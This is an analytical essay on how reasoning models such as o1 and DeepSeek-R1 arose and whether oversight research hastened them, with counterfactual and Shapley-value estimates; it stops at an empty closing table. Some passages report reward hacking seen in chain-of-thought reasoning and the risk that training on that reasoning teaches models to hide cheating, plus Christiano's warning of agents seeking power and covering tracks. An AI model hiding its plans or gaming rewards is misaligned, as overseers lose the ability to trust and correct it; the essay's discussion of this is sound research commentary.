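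They may also have learned from OpenAI's text. DeepSeek reports that many of the web answers in its pretraining data came from OpenAI's models, but says it didn't include them deliberately. It tested whether R1-Zero's method needed such text by applying the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before o1 could have influenced its data. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. On AIME 2025, they scored 18.1% and 4.6%.

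The experiment is good evidence that the method works without any text from o1, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek would have found the method without knowing about o1. DeepSeek doesn't make clear whether it ran the experiment before o1's launch in September 2024 or ran it later on a model from before the launch. If it ran the experiment before the launch, it had independently developed a working version of the method, and OpenAI's announcement mattered much less.

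Once a good reasoning model exists, other developers can reproduce most of its ability by training on its answers, so their success doesn't show whether they could have built a reasoning model without it. DeepSeek trained several smaller models to imitate 800,000 examples generated with R1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME after this training, but 47.0% when trained instead with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

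When the press reported on Q\* in November 2023, one commenter on an online forum warned that a simple method isn't necessarily quick to copy. Researchers had struggled for years to apply reinforcement learning to language models, and everyone already expected that some version would work. The hard part was finding the exact details that kept training from stalling. The commenter argued that hearing that someone else had found them would help very little, but a full paper would let others catch up fast.

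The next ten months fit this warning. Outsiders had a code name and many theories, but none released a comparable model before o1, which DeepSeek calls the first reasoning model. But R1 followed o1 by only four months, even though OpenAI had never published the full paper that the commenter thought fast copying would require. A well-prepared team apparently needed only a few sentences, two charts and some sample reasoning.

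DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1 came out, but it had been developing GRPO since at least February 2024 and may have begun work on R1 before o1's release. A less prepared team would have needed longer, so the four-month gap doesn't measure how hard the discovery was. OpenAI's own timetable overstates how long the research took, because the company spent part of the time between its first results and its launch on testing and on turning the research into a product.

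The commenter also noted that after AlphaZero succeeded, people quickly found a dozen earlier papers that made its training loop look obvious. It is easy to make the same mistake about reasoning models. STaR, which now looks like an obvious ancestor of R1-Zero, was one promising method among many in 2022, and readers had no way to know that a much larger version would beat the PRMs and tree searches.

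### Judging what a program can't check

R1-Zero's recipe needs answers that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* says that a language model can also check answers reliably if it has a short reference answer to compare them with. Neither method is dependable for essays or long reports, where many answers can be good. For such tasks, DeepSeek used human-made examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

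One response is to train better judges. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a reward model, trained with RLVR, that can use tools while it evaluates long answers. RLVR can train a judge because a judgment can have a known right answer even when the original task doesn't. If the people who prepare the data know which of two reports is better, a program can reward the judge whenever it picks that report. *OpenReward* builds its training data automatically, and it cites an earlier project, J1, that turned both checkable and uncheckable tasks into judgments of this kind.

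This work supports the oversight account more than R1 does. Amplification and debate were meant to help people evaluate work they can't easily check, and a judge that looks things up is a practical step toward that goal. But the training method comes from the engineering line, and so does much of the motive, because laboratories need rewards for open-ended tasks whether or not they care about supervision. A learned judge also makes errors that the model can exploit during training, a problem DeepSeek had avoided.

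Another response is to make open-ended tasks more checkable. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) takes a good reference answer and derives rewards from it that a program can compute. The experiments on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters compared several ways of training, using the average of five tests of open-ended writing and instruction following:

| Training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
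| None beyond the original model | 40.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with random rewards | 12.7 |
| Rewards for word overlap with the reference | 39.4 |
| Rewards from a learned reward model | 44.3 |
| Imitating 100,000 examples | 44.8 |

The new reference-based rewards beat all of these by more than two points. Random rewards ruined the model, and rewards that only counted shared words made it slightly worse, so the design of the check mattered a great deal. The result supports the engineering account, because a better automatic check improved the model more than a learned judge did. The improvement is modest and comes from one small model, though the researchers report a similar one on Qwen2.5. The method also still needs good reference answers.

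### PRMs, parallel attempts and tree search after R1

PRMs remained useful for choosing among answers. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), published soon after R1, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on a set of MATH problems when given extra computation and guided by a PRM. A 7-billion-parameter model beat both o1 and R1 on those problems and on AIME. The best way to spend the computation depended on the model, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem, much as Snell and colleagues had found.

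The PRM may account for only part of the win over R1, because a small model trained on R1's text could already beat R1 on AIME without a PRM if it made many attempts. DeepSeek had reported that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 83.3% when it took a vote among 64 answers, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer.

Parallel attempts also help R1. Voting raised its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%. At least one of 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems, so even a perfect verifier could have beaten the vote by only about 3 points. Verifiers can help more on harder problems, where the right answer is too rare to win a vote.

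*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared the main strategies on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters. No strategy was best in every case. The quality of a model's reasoning depended on the length of the reasoning and the difficulty of the problem, in a pattern that differed between models. The researchers divided the models into "short-horizon" and "long-horizon" groups based on these patterns. With the best strategy for each type of model, more computation kept improving the results. This favors the general idea of test-time compute, which all three accounts share, over any one group's way of using it.

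Tree search also remains in use. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) applies the search method from Go to language models as they answer, and cites Math-Shepherd and other research on PRMs. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (September 2026) uses trees in training and cites the 2016 AlphaGo paper. Its goal of expanding coverage addresses the weakness DeepSeek noticed in February 2024, when reinforcement learning made its model more reliable but didn't help it solve new problems. These projects are evidence that ideas from games can still improve reasoning models, but they came too late to show that those ideas produced the first ones.

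## Did the language of oversight speed the work up or only describe it?

R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5 show that a reasoning model doesn't need a process reward model (PRM), but oversight research could have sped up the work without supplying any component of the models. If calling a project safety research brought it people, computers or goodwill, then that description was partly responsible for the faster progress. Researchers have argued about this since OpenAI published its process supervision results in May 2023, but mostly about AI in general rather than reasoning models.

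### The negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is whatever a developer gives up, such as money, time or performance, to make an AI system do what people intend. If the tax is high, a company with competitors will be tempted to avoid it. OpenAI claimed that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics, because the safer method also gave better answers. On MATH, the PRM beat the outcome verifier by 5.8 percentage points. Lightman and colleagues hoped this would lead more developers to adopt process supervision.

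Their experiments tested only half of the claim, and readers on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, soon noticed. One found the safety arguments compelling but pointed out that the results were about capabilities and connected to safety only by analogy. Another, who had read just an excerpt, asked what an unaligned chain of thought would look like in a math problem and wondered how much "alignment washing" was going on, meaning ordinary capability research passed off as safety research. A third professed to be shocked that more careful human feedback had produced a better result.

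The "2 days in a day" solution from DeepMind's study is one answer to the question about mathematics. It is a small, harmless case of bad reasoning that gets a good result. OpenAI hadn't counted such cases, so the critics were right about the experiments, although this doesn't make the safety argument wrong or insincere.

The sarcastic reader also had a point, because OpenAI's comparison measures accuracy but leaves out the cost of 800,000 human labels. If spending that money on something else would have improved the model more, process supervision still carried an alignment tax. For DeepSeek the tax was positive, since it later decided that process reward models weren't worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

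### Would developers adopt a safety method that works better?

The fullest defence of OpenAI's idea appeared in September 2024, within two weeks of o1's launch. *The case for a negative alignment tax* assumes that competition to build more powerful AI won't stop. It argues that a safety method that makes models worse will therefore be hard to sustain, while even companies that don't care about safety will adopt one that improves their models. The ideal method would remove the danger and improve performance so much that nobody could compete without it.

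The post's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train InstructGPT. All the major laboratories adopted it because people preferred the resulting models. The post also cites Anthropic's 2022 finding that RLHF somewhat reduced the ability of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved larger ones.

The post's evidence from reasoning models is much weaker. The post calls o1 the strongest evidence so far that rewarding each step improves both capability and alignment, but OpenAI's announcement of o1 doesn't mention rewarding steps. It seems the post assumed that OpenAI used the same method in 2024 that it had recommended in 2023. Here the language of oversight affected who got credit for o1, but that doesn't show whether it sped up the research.

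Commenters also questioned the definition. One argued that RLHF mixes two goals, helpfulness and avoiding harm, and that a model would probably become even more capable if raters rewarded helpfulness and ignored harm, since users often complain about refusals. The post's defenders replied that some techniques inherently improve both safety and capability, and that companies would have to adopt them to stay competitive.

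Another commenter warned that safety research can improve AI on average without making safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. Suppose a safety method raises a model's score from 70 to 76, and a riskier method raises it to 80. A developer who chooses the safety method still gives up four points. Something like this happened to process supervision, which beat the outcome verifiers of 2023 before DeepSeek got better results from large-scale training on final answers.

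### Testing the label

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues proposed settling some of these arguments with data, by checking whether models' scores on safety benchmarks rise with their general capability. If they do, the scores will improve anyway as companies build better models, so higher scores are weak evidence of progress in safety research. According to a co-author's comment on *What just happened?*, about half of the benchmarks they tested were highly correlated with general capability, including tests of which answers people prefer. The researchers recommended reporting this correlation instead of arguing in words that a benchmark matters for safety.

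OpenAI's measure of process supervision fails this test by definition, because accuracy on competition mathematics is itself a measure of capability. DeepMind's trace errors, the wrong steps in solutions with right answers, look more promising. One can rank the five DeepMind systems from the earlier table by their final answers, then by their trace errors, and compare the two rankings. If *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks and *n* is the number of systems, the rank correlation is

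$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

A value of 1 would mean identical rankings. The two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair, so even the measure designed to catch bad reasoning mostly improved along with accuracy. This is only a rough indication, because five versions of one model make a very small sample and Ren and colleagues compared different models.

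A high correlation also doesn't make a method useless for safety, since PRMs could both reduce hidden mistakes and improve answers. And because the test concerns what a benchmark measures, it can't be used to determine whether anyone started or funded a project because of its label.

### From grading the reasoning to leaving it alone

When OpenAI published its results, Anthropic also favoured training AI on how it reaches an answer. In a statement of its views on safety, it suggested that limiting training to such methods might be the simplest way to avoid a range of problems. Its reasons were much the same as Ought's.

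Training that rewards only the final answer departs from this proposal, but many safety researchers came to accept it anyway. In a 2025 forum discussion, one of them gave some reasons. This training worked better and hadn't yet produced the unreadable reasoning that people had feared. It did produce plenty of cheating, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly, but the cheating was usually easy to see in the chain of thought.

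That last advantage can be lost if training penalizes a model for writing that it plans to cheat, because the model may learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway. By 2025, oversight researchers were therefore urging developers to keep reasoning readable and to consider what they would lose by training on it directly. OpenAI had taken a similar position when it launched o1.

Process-based training may never have had much support. A Google DeepMind researcher who worked on MONA, a later version of it, recalled perhaps five to ten enthusiasts there among thousands of employees. The researcher also thought that many people at OpenAI had preferred rewarding outcomes for safety reasons, because it avoided putting training pressure on the chain of thought. If so, safety arguments at OpenAI may have helped the method that produced reasoning models, and the papers on process supervision record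 only one side of an internal debate. But this is an outsider's memory, and it doesn't show that safety decided the matter, since OpenAI had an obvious reason to choose whichever method worked best.

The discussion also included a prediction that developers would ignore the advice against training on the chain of thought as soon as doing so became useful enough. Something similar had already happened to process-based training.

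### Ngo's accusation

In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo accuses alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic of repeatedly advancing AI while describing the work as alignment, until the distinction between the two lost most of its meaning. He says they justified projects by predicting what would happen without them, for example that someone else would build the system anyway or that safety research would lack the stronger models it needed. Ngo thinks the community was too afraid of criticizing powerful people to challenge these predictions.

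His evidence on human feedback is strong. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A researcher from the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate proposal, led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected the method to fail and later said a real chatbot needed it.

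Ngo also documents the safety case for larger language models. Dario Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. He then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics processors. By Ngo's account, he also did so to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

These cases show that people with safety motives built important parts of modern AI, but not that the work depended on those motives. Ngo writes that little distinguishes the human-feedback papers from what "a prescient capabilities-maximizer would have been doing". He means this as a criticism, but it also suggests that someone with no interest in safety might have written the same papers.

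He mentions reasoning models only once, in passing, saying it is easy to imagine that companies would have invented them while trying to automate alignment research, had they tried a few years earlier. This is a guess about something that didn't happen, and if anything it implies that the credit belongs elsewhere.

His view of oversight theory also fits badly with the oversight account. He says amplification and debate were "immediately decoupled" from the engineering their inventors went on to do. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither got very far. If he is right, those proposals gave the builders of o1 few working methods, although they could still have influenced how people thought.

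### The replies

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, agreed in the comments that alignment research often made AI more valuable and so sped up its development. He thinks this is basically inevitable, because many of the faults that customers notice most are alignment faults. But he says Ngo assumes the research had close to zero benefit. Marks argues that things could have gone worse. For instance, AI systems might not have produced readable text that roughly describes their thinking.

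Marks also defends starting with human feedback. If researchers tried debate first and it worked, they couldn't tell whether the success came from the debate or just from the human judgments that went into it. Ngo answers that he wants researchers to try to understand what is going on, and that asking only whether a method works teaches them very little.

Ngo declined to say how large the speed-up was. He told Marks that the answer depends on counterfactuals he doesn't think anyone can judge reliably, and he told another critic that his main charge is that people rationalized. The commenter Lukas objected that one can't discredit an approach for the harm it did without asking how large the harm was. Lukas has a point, because an essay can be right about people's bad reasoning and still leave open how much sooner anything arrived.

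The people Ngo criticizes have said less about his account of the history. Paul Christiano had argued earlier that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo cites the InstructGPT result as evidence against this. The researcher Beth Barnes told Ngo that the result is probably inflated because OpenAI had trained the model to please its raters. Ngo conceded in the comments that allowing for this could greatly shrink the hundredfold difference in size.

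Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, and Ngo objected publicly. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano warns that companies use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks. Ought had the same worry about outcome-based training in 2022. Christiano's statement doesn't discuss the historical argument.

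Irving comes closest to accepting part of the charge. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he wrote that technical safety work at AI companies "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He thought the arguments for doing it were correct in many cases, but they made him uneasy.

### Five ways a description could cause progress

Describing the work as safety research could have led to reasoning models sooner by helping to recruit people, secure computing power, choose the problem, justify the release of data or reduce objections. Each of these effects would leave different evidence.

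If safety arguments drew researchers to the work, that should show up in their own accounts of why they joined. Ngo, who was at OpenAI in 2021, remembers John Schulman giving safety reasons for WebGPT, roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Ngo says this persuaded several alignment-minded researchers to work on it, including Jacob Hilton. A member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls arguing at the time that this was a bad reason, which helps confirm that people were using it. Schulman and Hilton also co-wrote the 2021 verifier paper, so safety arguments may have helped bring together some of the people who built the verifier.

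For o1 itself, the evidence is thinner. Lightman's team wanted to know whether language models could solve unsolved problems, and no leading contributor has said that a safety argument brought them to the project. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who wrote the debate proposal, weren't there to recruit anyone. Irving had moved to DeepMind by 2020, Amodei left before OpenAI's main push on reasoning (going by Bob McGrew's dates), and Christiano left in 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

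A budget decision, or a first-hand account of one, could show that the oversight label helped the work get more computation. The evidence on GPT-3 comes close, since Amodei argued for scaling it up on safety grounds. Reasoning models need a strong pretrained model, so anything that sped up GPT-3 may have sped them up too. This is the strongest link between Ngo's evidence and reasoning models, but it concerns bigger language models and has nothing to do with grading steps. Noam Brown remembers that when OpenAI later argued about how much computation to give reasoning, people disagreed over how much the results mattered, and he doesn't mention a safety argument.

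Early plans and papers show that concerns about oversight influenced how researchers tried to improve reasoning much more than whether they tried. The evidence for that influence is good on one narrow question, whether to give models feedback on their steps or on their answers. DeepMind compared the two partly because of safety arguments, and OpenAI cited the same arguments when it repeated the comparison on a larger scale. But OpenAI had already chosen to work on mathematics and reasoning by 2021, because of what GPT-3 couldn't do.

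OpenAI's release of its 800,000 step labels is the obvious case where a safety argument favored publishing data. Lightman and colleagues believed that wider use of process supervision would be good for alignment, which is a reason to help others try it. Only a record of the internal decision could show whether OpenAI would otherwise have kept the labels private. The release did help research on process reward models, though automatic labels soon became a good substitute.

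Safety concerns also delayed publication. A commenter told Ngo that OpenAI had waited about six months to publish its paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size. Ngo then withdrew his claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold it back. The same member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team says he had pressed EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, not to publicize chain-of-thought prompting. He now doubts this made much difference, which fits how quickly others published the idea.

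Lowered objections are the hardest to document, because the evidence would be criticism that people decided not to make. In one example from his own past, Ngo voted down a post about the community's silence on AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. But that fear may have had nothing to do with a safety label. Many possible critics had no objection in principle anyway. In the survey reported in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, about 70% of more than 100 alignment researchers disagreed that research should be avoided if it had some chance of advancing capabilities. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to such research.

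OpenAI published GPT-f in 2020 and its mathematics verifier in 2021 without presenting either as a way to supervise AI. These two projects are the best test of whether the language of oversight sped the work up. Research on reasoning at OpenAI evidently did not need a safety argument to go ahead.

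## Estimating how much sooner each line of research brought reasoning models

Reasoning models might have arrived later if oversight research, game search or engineering had been missing. Any estimate of the delay depends on assumptions about what everyone else would have done. A simple model makes those assumptions explicit and shows how much the estimate changes with them.

### Multiple discovery

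Sociologists of science have studied a closely related question for a century, namely how often people independently make the same discovery or invention. They call such cases "multiples". Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at nearly the same time. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives these examples and mentions a list of nearly 150 multiples that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled in 1922.

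*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the sociologist Robert Merton's 1961 hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person is known to have made. If he was right, a discoverer usually deserves little counterfactual credit, because someone else would soon have made the same discovery.

But Merton thought that the timing of discoveries depends on what people do. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) pointed out that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If fewer people try, a discovery can be far from inevitable in any given period. He described a scientific genius as someone whose discoveries a whole group of other scientists would eventually have made between them, so by his account a person can be replaceable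 and still make discoveries happen much sooner.

He also argued that the additional discoverers are not superfluous, because other scientists may overlook a published discovery, and each repetition makes it more likely that they will notice and use it. This fits reasoning models quite well. STaR trained a model on its own successful reasoning in March 2022, but more than two years passed before anyone released a model like o1. Ideas that people reportedly had at the time but never published were even less likely to be noticed.

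In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tested Merton's claim on a much larger scale. They looked for papers that displaced their own most-cited reference, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper and not the old one. When several papers displaced the same reference, they counted this as a multiple. They concluded that breakthroughs do come in multiples, but that more of them had a large number of discoverers than the Poisson distribution in Merton's model predicts. They took this to mean that the discoveries weren't independent.

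Their measure of displacement, the disruption index, is controversial. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that its meaning is vague and that it doesn't measure what its users want it to. This criticism undermines the conclusion that breakthroughs in general are multiples. It has less effect on the finding that discoveries cluster, because Li and colleagues found the same pattern in three datasets that don't use the index, including Merton's 264 cases. If discoveries cluster, whatever makes a discovery possible for one team probably makes it possible for many at about the same time.

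### A model with constant rates

Suppose that several groups are looking for the same method independently, and that each has a constant chance of finding it in any given month. If group *i* has a yearly rate of λᵢ, it would take 1/λᵢ years on average by itself. When the groups work side by side their rates add up, so the expected wait until one of them succeeds is

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

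Let game search and engineering each have a rate of 0.5, oversight 0.25, and everyone else 0.25. These rates are invented, and they give the following waits:

| Groups at work | Combined rate | Expected wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 1.5 | 8 months |
| All except oversight | 1.25 | 9.6 months |
| All except game search | 1.0 | 12 months |
| All except engineering | 1.0 | 12 months |
| Everyone else alone | 0.25 | 48 months |

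Oversight therefore saves 1.6 months, and game search and engineering save 4 months each.

The 1.6 months is an average over the model's possible histories. Each group's chance of succeeding first is its share of the combined rate, which is one in six for oversight research. When oversight research would have come first, removing it delays reasoning models by another 9.6 months on average. Otherwise removing it changes nothing, so the overall average is a sixth of 9.6 months, or 1.6. Evidence about what actually happened should therefore change the estimate, because in this model oversight research saved 9.6 months on average if it supplied the decisive step towards o1, and nothing otherwise.

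All the waits and savings are inversely proportional to the rates, so halving every rate would double the wait to 16 months and the time saved by oversight to 3.2 months. As a rough check, OpenAI took roughly two years, from 2021 to mid-2023, to get its first convincing results, according to dates given by Bob McGrew and Jakub Pachocki. With a combined rate of 1.5 per year, the chance of waiting longer than two years is e⁻³, or 5%. So either the true rates were lower, or something held every group back at first.

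### Dividing the whole saving

Together, the three named groups cut the wait from 48 months to 8, saving 40 months. Their separate counterfactual savings add up to only 9.6 months, because when one group is removed from the estimate, the other two are still at work.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, makes the same point about calculus. Leibniz would have invented it without Newton, and Newton without Leibniz, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Sempere prefers a measure from game theory, the Shapley value, which gives each of them half the credit. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. If *v*(*S*) is what a set of players *S* achieves together, and there are *n* players in all, player *i* gets

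$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Weisstein's *Shapley Value* explains that the fraction is the probability that exactly the players in *S* come before player *i* in a random order. We can therefore calculate each player's value by listing every order, recording how much the player adds on arrival, and taking the average. Here the players are the three groups, and *v* is the number of months saved. We assume everyone else is working from the start, because the wait would be infinite if nobody were working.

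| Order of arrival | Oversight adds | Game search adds | Engineering adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight, games, engineering | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Oversight, engineering, games | 24 | 4 | 12 |
| Games, oversight, engineering | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| Games, engineering, oversight | 1.6 | 32 | 6.4 |
| Engineering, oversight, games | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Engineering, games, oversight | 1.6 | 6.4 | 32 |
| **Average** | **9.9** | **15.1** | **15.1** |

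Before rounding, the averages add up to exactly 40. Oversight's average saving is about six times its counterfactual saving, mainly because oversight comes first in two of the six orders and there cuts the wait from 48 months to 24.

Reasoning models would have arrived 1.6 months later if oversight research alone had been missing. Dividing credit for the total time saved among all the groups, without treating any group as having been there before the others, gives oversight research 9.9 months. The 1.6-month figure is the relevant one for judging whether oversight research sped things up, given that the other groups existed.

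Sempere goes further and recommends that people try to maximize their Shapley value, which can be bad advice once others have committed. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of benefit, or each fund a separate project worth 10. If they decide together, the separate projects are better, with a total benefit of 20. But if Bob has already paid his half of the joint project, Alice adds 15 units by joining him and only 10 by going elsewhere. Her Shapley value for joining is only 7.5, so maximizing it would lead her to choose the separate project.

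The Shapley value also depends on how we group the contributors. Suppose we split engineering into work on sampling and work on training, each with a rate of 0.25. The history is the same, and removing oversight would still delay reasoning models by 1.6 months. But oversight's Shapley value falls from 9.9 months to 8.8, while engineering's total rises from 15.1 to 17.6. In an example about vaccination, Sempere split a government into ten agencies, and a small charity's share of the credit dropped from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000. Lines of research have no natural boundaries, so this is a serious problem for using Shapley values to divide credit among them.

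### Groups that share people and ideas

In the model, the groups are independent, but Cobbe and Kosaraju worked on OpenAI's first mathematics verifier, on process supervision and on o1. If nobody had cared about oversight, they would probably still have worked on reasoning. If half of oversight's rate had moved to the other groups, removing oversight would lower the combined rate only to 1.375, and the delay would be 0.7 months instead of 1.6. If all of it had moved, there would be no delay.

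Removing one line of research can cause a longer delay if another line drew on its ideas. If a fifth of engineering's rate came from reading oversight papers, removing oversight research lowers the combined rate to 1.15 and delays reasoning models by 2.4 months.

Ideas can also mislead people. DeepSeek spent time on process reward models (PRMs) before dropping them, although its researchers probably learned something useful from the work. If oversight papers had lowered engineering's rate by 0.05 by misleading people, removing oversight would delay reasoning models by only 1.2 months. For oversight to have slowed the field overall, it would have had to lower the other groups' combined rate by more than its own rate of 0.25, and there is no sign that it did.

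### If every group was needed

So far, any group could have found the method alone. Suppose instead that a reasoning model needed one ingredient from each of the three groups, and that outsiders would have taken 12 months on average to replace any missing ingredient. Removing any one group now costs 12 months. If all three were missing and outsiders worked on the replacements at the same time, the expected delay would be the average of the longest of three waits:

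$$12 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 22 \text{ months}$$

The separate delays add up to 36 months, more than the 22 that the groups save together, whereas in the earlier case they added up to much less than the total. The Shapley value would give each group a third of the 22 months, or about 7.3.

R1-Zero's training method needed a capable pretrained model, answers that a program could check, and enough room for long reasoning, but these requirements don't correspond to the three groups. Each group may still have contributed something less tangible, such as a conviction that longer thinking was worth the extra computation. Claims that a contribution would have taken longer to replace need stronger evidence.

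### If base models set the date

All the groups may have been waiting for a capable enough base model. In the Latent Space interview, Noam Brown says that adding reasoning methods to GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would have gained almost nothing. He compares it to giving a pigeon a thousand years to think about chess. But he thinks reasoning models could have come earlier than they did. His interviewers suggest that developers needed GPT-4 and GPT-4o first, though they admit that this is untested.

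To put this into the model, suppose that the groups start looking *L* years before base models are strong enough, and that a method found early has to wait. If Λ is the combined rate, the expected delay after base models become strong enough is

$$\frac{e^{-\Lambda L}}{\Lambda}$$

| Head start | Delay with all groups | Delay without oversight | Saved by oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 months | 9.6 months | 1.6 months |
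| 1 year | 1.8 months | 2.8 months | 1.0 month |
| 2 years | 0.4 months | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |

If the search begins two years before the method can work, somebody has almost certainly found it by then, and oversight research brings reasoning models about 12 days sooner. This would also explain why independent discoveries of the same method cluster in time, since one improvement in base models makes the discovery possible for everyone.

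The experiments on small models support the idea of a threshold that depends on more than size. In early 2022, chain-of-thought prompting didn't help the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM, but STaR's training helped a 6-billion-parameter model on simple tasks. R1-Zero's method did much more for Qwen2-Math-7B, a 2024 model, raising its AIME score to nearly three times that of the ordinary instruction-trained version.

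The Qwen model was about the same size as the models of 2022, but its developers had trained it specifically for mathematics. So what a model learned in pretraining probably mattered more than its number of parameters. Brown may still be right that reasoning models could have come earlier, because a developer with better mathematical data might have crossed the threshold sooner with a small model. But these experiments used different tasks and methods, so they don't establish when developers could first have crossed it.

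If the threshold was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, then researchers who knew exactly what to do from that day could have brought o1 forward by at most 18 months, the time between the two releases. Ideas could still have made a difference, but far less than the 20 years that Brown suggested for certain forms of reasoning model.

### A precedent from human feedback

Researchers rarely quantify how much safety work has sped up AI. Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback, amplification and debate, has estimated his own effect. He guesses that his work on human feedback and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 accelerated AI by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and may have brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He calls them wild guesses, and they cover only his own involvement.

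He mainly argues that others would have done the same work. Companies would have adopted human feedback once it mattered commercially, and simpler kinds of training worked nearly as well in the meantime. He also expects safety research to account for only a small part of total progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed up AI.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks this badly underestimates the effect. He compared the release of ChatGPT to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI and gave human feedback most of the credit. He doubted that others were about to do the same, since the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had its own human-feedback program was Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team would have built ChatGPT anyway. Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent replacement,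 because Schulman had safety motives too.

Christiano also objected that crediting every important event this generously would make the effects add up to far more than the total change in investment. The same thing happens in the model when every group is necessary. They came closer to agreeing about the money after Habryka said he was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2–5%. They still disagreed about time. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16. Habryka thought this money went more directly into advanced AI than most investment did, and he expected the race between Google and Microsoft to add to the effect.

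Richard Ngo, who distrusts such counterfactuals in general, sides with Habryka in *What just happened?*. Habryka's test of independence is a good one, and reasoning research passes it more easily than human feedback did. The Google researchers behind chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting had no apparent connection with oversight research, and neither did Shen and colleagues, who trained a model to rank its own solutions before OpenAI published its verifier. Since more people could have done the same work, removing oversight research should have delayed reasoning models less than it would have delayed human feedback.

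The exchange also shows how uncertain such estimates are. Christiano and Habryka knew the history well and were discussing a single event, yet the midpoints of their ranges differ by a factor of about five.

### What a delay would have cost

A short delay can matter if the method is valuable enough. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the value of reasoning training by how many times more pretraining computation an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. It fitted a curve relating pretraining computation to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, found the amount of computation at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that amount by GPT-4o's. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the ratio was about 9. Across several models and tests, the central estimate was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

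Epoch AI also compared two Claude models from Anthropic, assuming that the newer one was essentially the older one with reasoning training. About half of the newer model's gain came from the training and half from letting it think longer. The longer thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so users paid for part of the improvement. Epoch AI had few data points and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on. About 10% of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and the gains were largest where answers are easy to check.

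To turn the factor of 10 into time, suppose that developers increase their training computation fourfold every year (an illustrative figure). A tenfold increase then takes

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 4} \approx 1.7 \text{ years}$$

or about 20 months. Losing oversight research for a delay of 1.6 months would therefore not have set AI back by 20 months. It would have meant 1.6 extra months in which the best models scored, on tests of this kind, about as well as if they were 20 months behind. With Epoch AI's full range, the gap is anywhere from nothing to 40 months. The shortage of training text might also have kept developers from closing a large gap by scaling alone.

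This calculation covers only the first reasoning models. A delay would also have pushed back later models that built on them, and it would have mattered more if developers would otherwise have made rapid improvements during those months.

### A range of estimates

This table gives the author's own estimates of how much sooner each line of research brought the first reasoning model, given that the other lines existed.

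| | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
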